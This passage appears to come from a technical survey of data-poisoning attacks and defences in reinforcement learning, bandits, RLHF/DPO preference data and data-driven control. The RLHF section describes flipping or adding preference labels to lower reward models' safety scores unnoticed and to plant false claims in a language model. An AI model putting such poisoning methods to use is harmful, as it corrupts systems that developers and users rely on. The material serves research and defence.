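When we add the two lines, the future values cancel, so the two rewards for moving must together exceed the two for staying by at least 2. In the clean log they fall short by 2, so the four rewards have to shift by 4 in total. The Euclidean norm of the changes is smallest, at $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$, when each reward shifts by 1. This swaps the rewards, so staying now earns a reward of 0 and moving earns 1. The solver of Ma and colleagues returned this log.

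Half of that cost comes from the margin. The minimum attack cost with a margin of $m$ is $1+m$, so an attacker who accepts a small enough margin could bring the cost arbitrarily close to 1.

Measured by the sum of absolute changes, every attack totals at least 4, but the attacker can concentrate the changes in a few records. Raising each of the two rewards for moving by 2 gives a total of exactly 4 and changes two records. One record is enough if the attacker accepts a slightly higher total. If the reward for moving from A is 4.23 instead of 0, the machine also moves away from B, even though the reward for that move is still 0, because the move takes it back to A.

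In a longer log, the attacker has to outweigh more genuine records. If the log contains each transition 100 times, the attacker must still shift the same four averages, but shifting all 400 rewards by 1 is a change of 20 in Euclidean norm and 400 in total absolute value. If the learner also rejects rewards outside the range 0 to 1, the attacker has to falsify at least half of the records to make moving as good as staying. An attacker limited to 5% would fail here because the machine's two actions differ a lot in value, but 5% can be enough when two policies are nearly tied.

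### Which policies an attacker can reach, and at what cost

Ma and colleagues prove that the attacker can force any target policy if the log contains every action in every state at least once. In their proof, the attacker sets the reward to $(1-\gamma)m$ for the target action and $-\gamma m$ for every other action. Adding the same constant to all rewards doesn't change which policy is best, so the attacker can also use 1 for the target action and 0 for the others. Limiting the range of rewards therefore doesn't stop an attacker who can rewrite them all.

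The cost depends on how bad the target policy looked in the clean log. In each state, take the value of the best other action, subtract the value of the target action and add the margin. Let $\Delta$ be the largest result, or 0 if none is positive. If the log has $n$ records and at least $n_{\min}$ for every combination of state and action, the cheapest attack satisfies

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\,n_{\min}^{1/p}\ \le\ \lVert r'-r\rVert_p\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\,n^{1/p}.$$

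The lower limit holds because the attacker must close a gap of $\Delta$ between two action values, so at least one of them must move by at least $\Delta/2$. A change in rewards can recur at every step, which multiplies its effect on the values by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Some average reward must therefore change by at least $(1-\gamma)\Delta/2$, and that average is taken over at least $n_{\min}$ records. For the upper limit, the attacker raises the value of every target action by $\Delta/2$ and lowers the value of every other action by the same amount. This changes no reward by more than $(1+\gamma)\Delta/2$.

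For the machine, $\Delta=10-9+1=2$, and the Euclidean cost must lie between $\tfrac12\times0.1\times2=0.1$ and $\tfrac12\times1.9\times2\times\sqrt4=3.8$. The actual cost is 2. Because the range is wide, and widens as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the limits are more useful for showing what the cost depends on than for predicting it.

In a maze experiment from the same paper, the attack could be concentrated in a single record. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary cell it enters and 10 for each grey one, and gains 2 on reaching the goal, where it then stays and earns nothing more. The best policy goes around the grey cells, but the attacker wants the agent to go straight through them. When Ma and colleagues minimised the Euclidean norm of the changes to the rewards, with a margin of 0.1, it came to 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the clean rewards. When they minimised the sum of absolute changes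 instead, the attack altered only one record, raising the reward for trying to go up at the goal by 3.27. The agent can collect that reward forever, so arriving sooner is worth crossing two grey cells. A range check would catch this change, because 3.27 is more than any genuine reward in the maze.

### Must the attacker know the learner's estimator?

Few real attackers would know as much as these calculations assume. The attacker has to know how the learner turns the log into estimates. Ma and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows which estimate of the transition probabilities the learner will pick if several fit the log equally well.

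How much attackers need to know depends on how small their changes to the log must be. If the target action always has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0, the target policy is best whatever the discount factor and transition probabilities, so an attacker who can rewrite the whole log needs to know neither. The swapped rewards in the two-state log have this form. The attack on the maze is more fragile because it relies on the exact value of future rewards, and a learner with a much lower discount factor would not cross the grey cells to reach them.

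The same holds for how the learner summarises repeated rewards. If it uses the median instead of the mean, one huge reward among a hundred ordinary ones has almost no effect, but shifting all hundred by the same amount moves the median exactly as far as the mean. Ma and colleagues prove that for every norm with $p\ge1$, some smallest successful attack, as measured by that norm, shifts all rewards for the same state and action equally. Spreading the changes therefore does not make the attack larger by these measures, although it alters many more records.

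False rewards cannot mislead behaviour cloning, which copies the logged actions and ignores rewards. They also have no effect if an engineer recomputes the rewards from the recorded states and discards the logged ones. In either case, the attacker has to change the states or actions.

### Falsifying a policy's test results

A hospital can't simply try a new treatment policy on patients, so it may estimate from past records how well the policy would have done. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. An attacker who distorts the estimate can get a bad policy approved or a good one rejected without changing the policy.

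Many evaluation methods give more weight to past cases in which the doctors happened to act as the new policy would. For a patient's history of $T$ steps, the weight is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\hat\pi_b$ an estimate of how the doctors behaved. If the new policy always gives a drug that doctors gave half the time, a history of ten visits with the drug each time has a weight of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. If falsified records lower the estimate from one half to 0.4, the weight rises to $2.5^{10}$, about 9,500. A small error in each step thus multiplies over a long history.

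Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, let an attacker alter a share $\varepsilon$ of the transitions, each by a limited distance. The inner problem is fitting the model used for evaluation, and the attacker tries to maximize the error in the policy's estimated value. They solve the attacker's problem approximately with inverse-Hessian gradients, changing the records that most influence the estimate. Altering 3 to 5% of the recorded states produced errors of more than 340% in a simulation of HIV treatment and 100% in a standard control task, driving an underpowered car up a hill. Random changes within the same limits had little effect.

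None of the five evaluation methods was safe on every task. In one set of tests, a method that fits action values directly had errors of 343 to 441% on HIV treatment but less than 0.1% on the car task. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, had an error of at most 0.1% on HIV treatment but 100% on the car task. A version that doesn't divide by the sum was wrong by billions of percent on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Moderate errors are more dangerous, because an analyst would immediately reject an estimate that far off.

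The changes to individual records in these tests could be large, up to half the typical distance between two recorded states. The attacker also knew the data, the policy under evaluation, the discount factor and the fitting method. Lobo and colleagues defend this assumption for healthcare, where developers often publish models so that others can check them.

### Removing rare behaviour from the log

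A learner trained on a log gets little information about situations that the log rarely contains. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) exploit this weakness in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They measure coverage with $d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, the ratio of how often a policy would take action $a$ in state $s$ to how often the log contains that pair. If this ratio is never above $C$, the corresponding ratio for a sequence of $l$ steps is at most $C^l$. With $C=3$, a five-step manoeuvre could be up to 243 times rarer in the log than in the policy's behaviour.

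The attack groups similar states and actions, finds the rarest short sequences of these groups, and alters them slightly to resemble common ones. It could alter at most 1% of the data, and could change each state and action by at most 5% of its size. On three simulated robots and a driving simulator, policies trained on the poisoned data by four algorithms had returns 83% lower on average than policies trained on clean data. When the attacker grouped the data using features from a trained agent, returns were 90% lower. For one walking robot, the return of conservative Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, fell from 3,132 to 438.

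These results weaken the objection that an attacker must know the estimator, because the attack on the raw data isn't tailored to any one algorithm. The attack also needs little access, since an attacker who could choose from only 1% of the log still cut the walking robot's return to 952. An anomaly detector could barely tell poisoned records from clean ones, so a defender who wants assurance may need to certify the policy instead of filtering the data.

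The theory only partly explains the size of the damage. Zhou and colleagues show that poor coverage raises an upper limit on the error in action values, but the error itself need not rise with the limit. Behaviour cloning, which uses no action values, lost 86% of its return on the walking robot, about as much as the other methods. Deleting the rare sequences also did less harm than altering them. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from the false examples the attack creates, not just from missing ones.

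### Comparisons made by people

Developers also train language models on recorded data, but the data contain human judgments instead of numerical rewards. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model $R$ to predict these choices, usually assuming that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability $\sigma(R(y)-R(y'))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

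An attacker can add comparisons or flip existing ones. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many added comparisons are needed to force a target policy. For a linear reward model, no added comparison can pull the training gradient towards the target parameters by more than 0.278, the constant that also limits poison in logistic regression. The genuine comparisons pull the other way, and their combined pull usually grows with their number, so an attacker who wants one exact model must supply a share of the data rather than a fixed number of comparisons. The theory is less definite for an attacker who accepts any policy close to the target. The paper's upper limits on the number of comparisons required grow with the dataset, but its lower limit for DPO shrinks and eventually becomes uninformative.

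They also find that the further the target is from the reference model, the more strongly DPO resists attack compared with RLHF. This comparison too is informative only if the clean dataset is small or the target is very distant. The attacker they assume knows the environment fully and can write an answer with any desired features, which makes these attacks easier than real ones.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies label flipping in DPO for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a normalising term. Let $v$ be the preferred answer's features minus the other's, $\beta$ how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model, and $z$ the model's current score for the pair. Flipping the label changes the pair's gradient from $-\beta(1-\sigma(z))v$ to $\beta\sigma(z)v$. The difference is $\beta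 v$, whatever the model's parameters. To cancel the clean loss's gradient $g$ at the target parameters, the attacker therefore needs to flip a set of pairs whose vectors $\beta v$ add up to $-g$.

Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, but a lower bound on its size is easy to calculate. The features have length at most 1, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, and the attacker needs at least $\lVert g\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips. If $\beta=1$ and the clean gradient is 0.05 per comparison, that is 2.5% of the labels. In a test on 50 real comparisons, Yang and colleagues chose seven flips, computed the policy they produce, and recovered all seven with a fast greedy method. This shows that the method can find an attack known to exist, but the test did not measure how many flips a harmful policy would take. In neural networks, the effect of a flip also changes during training.

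### Small budgets in real language models

In experiments, attacks on language models often succeed with little poisoned data, probably because the attacker wants to induce one behaviour rather than a whole policy. *PoisonBench* (2024) varied the share of poisoned comparisons from 0.01 to 5% and found that even very small shares could noticeably change how often a model mentioned a chosen name. In one of its tests, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels was more vulnerable than others. This is consistent with the difference between random label errors and errors chosen by an attacker. *SAFER* (2025) flipped between 0.5 and 5% of the labels used to train reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. By targeting the pairs that mattered most for safety, the attack substantially lowered the models' safety scores while largely preserving how well they scored ordinary conversation.

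A developer who checks only overall accuracy could miss such an attack. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) had already found that adding poisoned pairs to the training data left reward models' accuracy on clean pairs about the same.

Ordinary users may be able to poison the data through feedback buttons. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) considered a user who can choose prompts and rate answers but cannot write the answers. To find an upper limit on what such feedback could achieve, they first gave the attacker direct access to the data. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The model then chose the planted false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open answers, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Some of the claims were about invented creatures, so the clean data contained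 no evidence against them, much as with an unknown trigger phrase. The researchers also planted false financial news and insecure programming habits.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence against label flips. The length of $\beta v$ doesn't depend on the label, so the developer can calculate how much damage each flip could do without knowing which labels are false. If the attacker can flip at most $K$ labels, the developer discards the $K$ pairs whose flips could do the most damage.

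The test used 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, a deliberately severe case. When the attacker flipped the most damaging pairs, the defence reduced the trained policy's divergence from the clean one from 0.155 to 0.018. This is close to the best case for the defence, because it discards the kind of pair that this attacker flips. Against an attacker with a target policy, adding the defence to a penalty on large changes reduced the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118. The developer must also guess $K$. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defence discards useful comparisons. When the attacker flipped fewer labels, the loss of good data could outweigh the protection.

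## Bandits and reinforcement learning during operation

Many systems learn while they work. A news site that chooses which headline to show may update its estimates after every visit, so an attacker can watch how it reacts to one false click before sending the next. The site's choices also determine which data it collects, because it learns nothing about headlines it doesn't show. An attacker who makes a headline look bad early can therefore stop the site from gathering the evidence that would correct the mistake.

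### Attacking a stream of data

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a learner that updates its parameters with each new example as it arrives. At step $t$, the attacker sees the parameters $\theta_t$ and the incoming example $z_t$ and can replace it with another example $a_t$, without knowing what will arrive later. The attacker wants to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[\lambda\,g(\theta_t)+c(z_t,a_t)\big],\qquad\text{where}\quad \theta_{t+1}=f(\theta_t,a_t).$$

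Here $f$ is the learner's update rule, $g$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, $c$ is the penalty for the change, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. This is a control problem of the kind reinforcement learning solves, with the learner as the environment. The state is the learner's parameters and the incoming example, and the action is the attacker's replacement for that example.

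The attacker has to plan ahead because each change is penalised only once but has a lasting effect. Suppose a learner keeps a running average that moves 1% of the way towards each new reading, and the attacker discounts the future by 1% per step. The total discounted effect of one false reading is then about 50 times its effect on the next step. A greedy attacker, who looks only one step ahead, will reject many changes that are worth making.

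Zhang and colleagues tested this on a learner that estimates the centres of two groups of numbers. The true centres were −1 and +1, the learner's estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push them to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the total cost was 3,643 if the attacker did nothing and 3,372 for a greedy attacker. An attacker who planned 100 steps ahead before each change reduced it to 1,265. Knowing all the future data would have reduced it only to 1,256. The planning attacker made large changes early and then needed only small ones to hold the estimates in place.

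This attacker therefore lost little by not knowing the future, although it knew the learner's update rule exactly and could alter every example. Planning was also slow, taking up to 24 hours for 300 steps in the tests on real data.

### Bandits and regret

In that stream, the same examples arrive whatever the learner does. The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which the learner's choices affect the data it sees. The learner has $K$ options, called arms, and each arm $a$ has an unknown average reward $\mu_a$. In each round $t$, the learner picks one arm $I_t$ and sees only that arm's reward. For the news site, the arms are headlines and the reward is a click.

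The regret after $T$ rounds is the average reward the learner has missed by not always choosing the best arm:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\max_a\mu_a-\mu_{I_t}\big).$$

If one headline attracts 5% of visitors and another 4%, showing the weaker one 1,000 times costs 10 clicks.

A learner has to try every arm to find the best one, but it can soon stop trying the bad ones. It needs on the order of $(\log T)/\Delta^2$ trials to tell apart two arms whose averages differ by $\Delta$. Each trial of the worse arm adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the regret is of order $(\log T)/\Delta$. One standard learner, $\epsilon$-greedy, usually picks the arm with the highest average so far and occasionally picks at random. Another, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each arm's average, larger for arms it has tried less often, and picks the arm with the highest total.

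### Why a handful of false rewards is enough

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed that this efficiency makes both learners easy to attack. Their attacker sees which arm the learner picks and the resulting reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker aims to make the learner almost always pick a chosen inferior arm.

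Suppose the better of two arms pays 0.1 on average and the worse one pays 0, with noise of about 0.1 in each reward. An $\epsilon$-greedy learner tries both arms once and then picks at random with probability $1/t$ in round $t$. In 10,000 rounds it makes about eight random picks, and half of them are the worse arm. Including the first trial and an occasional early mistake, it picks the worse arm about six times.

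Now suppose the attacker lowers every reward from the better arm by 0.2, so that this arm seems to yield −0.1. The learner then sees the original gap between the arms in reverse, and it picks the better arm only about six times in 10,000 rounds. The attacker's roughly six changes add up to 1.2 and make the learner lose almost 1,000 in reward. A run ten times as long would need only one or two more changes, because the number of random picks grows with the logarithm of time.

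In the simulation by Jun and colleagues, the learner picked the worse arm 9,994 times with the attack and six times without it. The attacker didn't know the arms' true average rewards and had to estimate them from the observed rewards, with a safety margin for error, but the total change it made to the rewards still grew only with $\log T$. An attacker who raised the target arm's rewards instead would have to change them in nearly every round.

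UCB did no better against the attack, picking the inferior arm in all but two of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without the attack. Most of the total change to the rewards came near the start, when the attacker lowered the better arm's average so far that UCB rarely chose it again. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2020) later proved a lower bound on the total change needed to attack UCB and gave an attack that nearly reaches it.

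These attackers could set a reward to any number, but a click is either 0 or 1. An attacker on the news site could therefore erase clicks on the other headlines but couldn't push their averages below zero. This still works if the target headline gets some genuine clicks, but the learner needs more trials to distinguish it from the others.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an attack that no longer requires knowing the learner's algorithm. The attacker estimates how much better each arm is than the target arm, adds a margin for error, and lowers the arm's reward by that total whenever the learner picks it. This works against any learner whose regret without an attack is of order $\log T$, and the total change to the rewards is again of order $\log T$. Against UCB, the attack had to change the rewards much more than the attack designed for UCB did.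 Liu and Shroff concluded that no good bandit algorithm can survive such attacks, but their theorem does not rule out that a learner could resist by accepting more regret on clean data.

### How large each change must be in reinforcement learning

In full reinforcement learning, the learner's actions also determine which states it visits. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) study Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step, Q-learning moves one entry towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The attacker sees the table and can change any number of rewards, each by at most $b$.

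Let $G$ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the best action's value exceeds the target action's in the clean environment. If the attacker has one target action in every state, then

$$b<\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,G\ \text{ means failure,}\qquad b>\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,G\ \text{ means that an attack can succeed.}$$

The attack succeeds if the learner follows the target policy in all but a finite number of steps. The same two factors appeared, for the same reasons, in the limits on how much an attacker must change the rewards in a recorded log.

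In the two-state machine with $\gamma=0.9$, staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9, so $G=1$. An attacker who wants it always to move fails if $b$ is below 0.05 and can succeed if $b$ is above 0.95. The formulas alone don't determine whether the attacker can succeed between those values. An attacker who always makes the same change to the same action needs $b$ slightly above 0.5, which lowers the reward for staying to just under 0.5 and raises the reward for moving to just above 0.5.

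Above the upper threshold, the attack may still be slow. Zhang and colleagues used a chain of five states in which each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wanted the learner to walk into the wall whenever it was at the left-hand end. The thresholds were 0.0069 and 0.132. With changes of up to 0.2 that didn't depend on the learner's progress, the learner's table disagreed with the target for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. With changes of up to 1 that did depend on the learner's progress, the average was about 30 steps.

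The fixed attack has to wait for the learner's random exploration to reach the states the attacker cares about, and this wait can grow exponentially with the number of states. The adaptive attack uses false rewards to lead the learner to the most distant of these states, teaches it the target action there, then moves on to the next. Zhang and colleagues prove that in grid-like environments this takes polynomial time if the attacker cares about few states. But the speed advantage depends on large changes to the rewards. With $b=0.1$, which is below the upper threshold of 0.132, both attacks still worked, but the adaptive ones were no faster than the fixed ones.

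When the total change is limited, the attacker also has to ration that budget. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests attackers who know neither the learner nor the environment. An attack that altered the reward at every step ran out of budget early, after which the learner received true rewards and the attack performed poorly. An adaptive attack made the learner choose mostly target actions, even with a budget slightly smaller than the theory required.

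### Changing the environment

An attacker may be able to influence the state that follows an action as well as the reward. In stock management, for example, supply and demand determine the next state, and false orders change both. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) compares attacks on rewards with attacks on transitions for a learner that maximises its average reward per step.

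They prove that changing rewards can force any target policy if the rewards may take any value. Changing transitions sometimes can't force the target policy. In the two-state machine, for example, always moving earns nothing wherever the moves lead, so changing the transitions can't force that policy. When an attack on transitions does work, the attacker can make the unwanted actions lead more often to the state with the worst prospects.

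The attack that needs the least manipulation against a learner that plans once may need a lot against one that keeps learning. If the attack alters the rewards for the target actions, the attacker has to alter them at every step, even after the learner has adopted the target policy. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the target actions alone and make only the other actions look worse. A learner with low regret soon stops choosing those actions, so the average manipulation per step falls towards zero. The attacker has to know the environment but not the learning algorithm.

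A limit on rewards can block this approach. If the machine's rewards must lie between 0 and 1, moving already has the lowest possible reward, so the attacker can make staying look worse only by also raising the reward for moving, and must keep doing so forever. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that with bounded rewards, an attacker who can change only rewards or only the learner's actions may fail even with full knowledge of the environment. An attacker who can change both succeeds with total manipulation of order $\sqrt T$ against any learner with near-optimal regret.

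### Before or after the choice

Defenders want a learner whose regret grows gradually with the total corruption $C$. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, gave the first such learner for an attacker who has to act before the learner's choice. In each round the learner sets a probability for each arm, the attacker changes the rewards of any arms, and only then does the learner draw an arm. They define

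$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\lvert r'_t(a)-r_t(a)\rvert,$$

where $r_t(a)$ is the clean reward and $r'_t(a)$ the corrupted one.

Their learner runs several copies of a simple method that eliminates arms once they look clearly worse than the best. It uses the more cautious copies only in a small, random share of rounds. A copy that handles 1% of the rounds receives on average only 1% of the corruption, and any arm it eliminates is also eliminated for the less cautious copies. The learner doesn't need to know $C$. Its regret contains a term proportional to $C/\Delta$, which is large when the arms' average rewards are close. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) removed the division by $\Delta$ from this term.

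This defence relies on the attacker not knowing which arm the learner will draw. The attacker in Jun and colleagues' paper acts after the learner has chosen, so it knows the arm. A bot that sees which advertisement a page has displayed before deciding whether to click also knows it.

Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the attacker has a budget of 100, of which each change from 1 to 0 uses 1. An attacker who acts after the learner chooses needs to change the reward only when the learner picks the good arm. A learner that tries all arms equally often then sees only zeros for 1,000 rounds and loses 900 in reward by choosing the other arms. An attacker who acts before the learner chooses must change the good arm's reward in every round to keep it hidden, so the budget lasts only 100 rounds.

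Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that this difference is general. An attacker who acts after the learner chooses an arm can force regret of order $KC$ on any learner, while the corresponding term for an attacker who acts before the choice is of order $C$. They also show that a learner that knows $C$ can achieve nearly the best possible regret, of order $(\log T)/\Delta$ per inferior arm plus $KC$.

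To do this, the learner widens its margin of error for each arm by $C/N$, the most that corruption can have moved the arm's average after $N$ trials, before it eliminates any arm. If $C=100$ and the gap $\Delta$ is 0.1, then, ignoring random noise, it eliminates the worse arm after about $3C/\Delta=3{,}000$ trials, losing about 300 in total reward. With a gap of 0.01 it needs about 30,000 trials, but each loses a tenth as much reward, so the total loss is the same.

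The regret bounds also depend on whether regret is measured in clean or corrupted rewards. Wang and colleagues use clean rewards, which suits false clicks. Lykouris and colleagues use corrupted ones, which suits a restaurant that really is less pleasant while builders work next door. The two definitions of regret differ by at most $2C$, which hardly matters when the bound already grows in proportion to $C$. The difference does matter in Ito's (2021) setting, where learners see the results of all $N$ options in every round. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* proves that the best achievable regret there is of order $(\log N)/\Delta+\sqrt{C(\log N)/\Delta}$. Regret can grow this slowly with $C$ only if corrupted results count as real, because an attacker who hides the differences between options for a while can make the learner lose clean rewards in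 proportion to $C$.

### The price of not knowing the budget

Few owners know how much corruption to expect. A learner can use an overestimate of $C$, but its regret then grows with the estimate even if nobody attacks.

A learner that doesn't know $C$ can't have both low regret on clean data and strong protection against an attacker who acts after the learner chooses. If its regret on clean data is $R_T$, an attack of roughly that size can make its regret grow in proportion to $T$. As in the two-arm example, a learner with low regret seldom returns to an arm that looks bad, so the attacker has few rewards to falsify.

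Wang and colleagues give a learner that doesn't know $C$ and has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}+KC^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. They prove that no learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ on clean data can have a corruption term that grows more slowly than $C^2$. For a million rounds and a few arms, leaving out constants, such a learner has regret of about 1,000 on clean data and about 10,000 when $C=100$, and the guarantee becomes worthless at $C=1{,}000$. A learner with logarithmic regret would do much better on clean data, but an attacker could defeat it with corruption equal to a small multiple of $\log T$, where $\log T$ is about 14.

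The learner can do better against an attacker who acts before the learner chooses. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) runs several learners, each designed for a different guess at $C$, and a supervising algorithm that learns which one to use. Its regret is of order $\sqrt T+C$, and it does not need to be given $C$. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023) proves the same form of bound when the attacker corrupts the transitions and the losses can also change from round to round.

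Even then, not knowing $C$ can weaken the guarantees that are possible. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who sets prices and learns from the responses. It rules out a class of high-probability guarantees that hold for every $C$ without knowledge of it and keep regret on clean data below the order of $\log^2 T$. This is true even if the attacker fixes the whole attack in advance.

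### Linear bandits in 2026

A site with thousands of headlines can't test each one separately. In a linear bandit, $d$ numbers describe each arm, and the average reward is a weighted sum of them, so every trial gives information about the other arms. If the weights stay fixed and the attacker acts after the learner's choice, a learner that knows $C$ can reach a regret of order $d\sqrt T+dC$, apart from logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve on this order. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) achieved this with a learner that gives less weight to observations it is more uncertain about.

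The problem is harder if an adversary can also change the true weights in every round. Learners for this problem usually divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that arm, to make up for the rounds in which they didn't choose it. A reward from an arm chosen with a probability of 1% is therefore multiplied by 100. An attacker who acts after the choice can wait for the rare arm and move the learner's estimate by 100 with a change of 1, while one who acts before the choice gains little, because the learner will probably pick another arm.

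*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) introduced this problem and limited the effect of rarely chosen arms, but only with regret of order $\sqrt{d^3T}+dC$. It left open whether the first term could be reduced to $d\sqrt T$, which Di and Gu (2026) proved possible in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. Their learner estimates rewards without dividing by the probability of choosing each arm, so a rarely chosen arm no longer magnifies the corruption. With $d=10$ and a million rounds, the first term falls from about 31,600 to 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

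This settles how much regret is unavoidable, but not how to reach that level in practice. With infinitely many arms, Di and Gu's learner has to replace them with a finite list whose length grows exponentially with $d$. It also needs $C$ as an input.

| Problem | When the attacker acts | Does the learner know $C$? | Order of the regret | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ arms | Before the choice | No | $(\log^2 T)/\Delta$ per inferior arm, plus $C$ | Logarithmic factors |
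| $K$ arms | After the choice | Yes | $(\log T)/\Delta$ per inferior arm, plus $KC$ | Constants |
| $K$ arms | After the choice | No | $\sqrt{KT}+KC^2$ | None in $T$ and $C$ if regret on clean data is of order $\sqrt T$ |
| Linear, fixed weights | After the choice | Yes | $d\sqrt T+dC$ | Logarithmic factors |
| Linear, changing weights | After the choice | Yes | $d\sqrt T+dC$ | Logarithmic factors and computing time |

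The last two results can't carry over unchanged to a learner that doesn't know $C$. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) points out that an attack of order $R_T/d$, where $R_T$ is the learner's regret on clean data, is enough to make such a learner's regret grow in proportion to $T$. If $R_T$ is of order $d\sqrt T$, the attacker needs about $\sqrt T$, or 1,000 over a million rounds. A learner that knew $C$ would keep its regret well below $T$ against the same attack.

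Even a learner that knows $C$ loses reward to the corruption itself. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves this with an example in which the learner sees a number $x$ between −1 and 1 before each choice between two arms. The first arm always pays 0, and the second pays either $x$ in every round or $-x$ in every round. For the first $C$ rounds, the attacker changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner picks the second arm. The learner sees only zeros, so it can't tell which case it is in. However it chooses, its loss averaged over the two cases is 1/4 per round, or $C/4$ over these rounds.

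## Controllers designed from measured data

An engineer who can't work out the physics of a machine can record how it responds to commands and design a controller from the log. The controller is a policy, as in reinforcement learning, but its states and actions are quantities such as temperature and heating power. Because the design depends on the log, an attacker who falsifies the log can make a working machine unstable. In the simplest setting, one kind of change to the log does this whatever design method the engineer uses.

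### Linear systems and feedback

Let $x(k)$ be the difference between a tank's temperature and its set point at step $k$, and $u(k)$ the adjustment to the heating. If half of any difference disappears by itself at each step, the tank follows $x(k+1)=0.5\,x(k)+u(k)$. With several measured quantities and several inputs, the same equation becomes

$$x(k+1)=Ax(k)+Bu(k),$$

where the matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves on its own and $B$ the effect of the inputs.

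A feedback controller sets the input in proportion to the state, $u(k)=Kx(k)$. The machine and controller form a closed loop, $x(k+1)=(A+BK)x(k)$. The loop is stable if every deviation shrinks to zero over time, which happens exactly when all eigenvalues of $A+BK$ have absolute values below 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the loop multiplies certain states at each step. The tank has only one eigenvalue, $0.5+K$, so any $K$ between −1.5 and 0.5 gives a stable loop.

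To choose among stable controllers, engineers often minimise a quadratic cost, the sum over all steps of $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$. The weights $Q$ and $R$ set how much deviations and control effort matter. For a single state with $b=1$ and both weights equal to 1, the lowest total cost from state $x$ is $px^2$, where

$$p=1+\frac{a^2p}{1+p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad K=-\frac{ap}{1+p}.$$

For the tank this gives $p=1.13$ and $K=-0.27$, so each step leaves 23% of the deviation instead of 50%.

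### From a log to a controller

Indirect designs first estimate $A$ and $B$ from the recorded states and inputs, usually by least squares, and then compute $K$. Direct designs compute $K$ from the data without estimating $A$ and $B$. Many rely on a 2005 result by Jan Willems and colleagues that if the inputs varied enough and there was no noise, every trajectory the machine can follow is a combination of pieces of the recorded one. Such a log also determines $A$ and $B$. For example, if the tank starts at 1, falls to 0.5 without heating and then rises to 1.25 with an input of 1, these two transitions give $a=0.5$ and $b=1$.

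The same two-level problem applies here. The recorded trajectory is the training set, the design of $K$ is the inner problem, and the attacker's score is the control cost or instability of the real machine under that $K$. The attacker moves first and the designer responds. Unlike emails, neighbouring examples in a trajectory overlap, because each recorded state is the outcome of one transition and the start of the next. One false reading therefore corrupts two examples.

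The defender can also be the one who poisons the data. In *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025), an adversary tries to learn from a system's data which inputs would do the most damage, and the defender perturbs the data so that the adversary learns the wrong ones.

### Changing only the rewards

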